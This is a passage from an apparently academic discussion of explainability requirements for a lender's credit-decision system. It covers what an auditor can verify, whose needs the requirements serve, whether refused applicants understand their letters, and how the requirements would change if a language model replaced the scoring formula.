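The fourth clause depends most on what the auditor can access. An auditor who sees scores can expose the penalty with one test pair, but one who sees only decisions can't verify that the effect is exactly zero. *Model-agnostic auditing a lost cause?* (Hansen, 2023) questions whether audits that work the same way for any model are valid when the stakes are high and the parties' values or interests conflict. The auditor would also need protection against false answers to the test applications.

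### Whose requirements these are

The choice of clauses favours some people over others. These five don't help developers with debugging. The second uses approved applicants for comparison, which suits a refused applicant better than a developer looking for unusual cases. No clause tests whether applicants understand their letters. The refused applicant's letter would give low savings as the main reason and then recommend paying off $8,000 of debt. Both statements are true, but the applicant might well find them contradictory. A sixth clause could test applicants the way the third tests officers.

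This is a drawback of fixed requirements, but using the word "explainable" instead doesn't avoid it. If nobody defines the word, the lender chooses a meaning, and applicants may never learn that there was a choice. They can at least object to a written requirement. The interviews and mixed panels that Haufe and colleagues recommend would help only if they included people the system had refused.

The clauses would also need revising if the lender replaced its formula with a language model. The second clause would no longer make sense, because the model would not have a weight for each feature. The fourth would need a new test if the model gave decisions without scores, and the fifth would have to cover any settings that control randomness. Only the first and third could stay almost unchanged, because they test the system's decisions and people's understanding of them. Even so, the lender would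 find it much harder to work out how far its advice holds.
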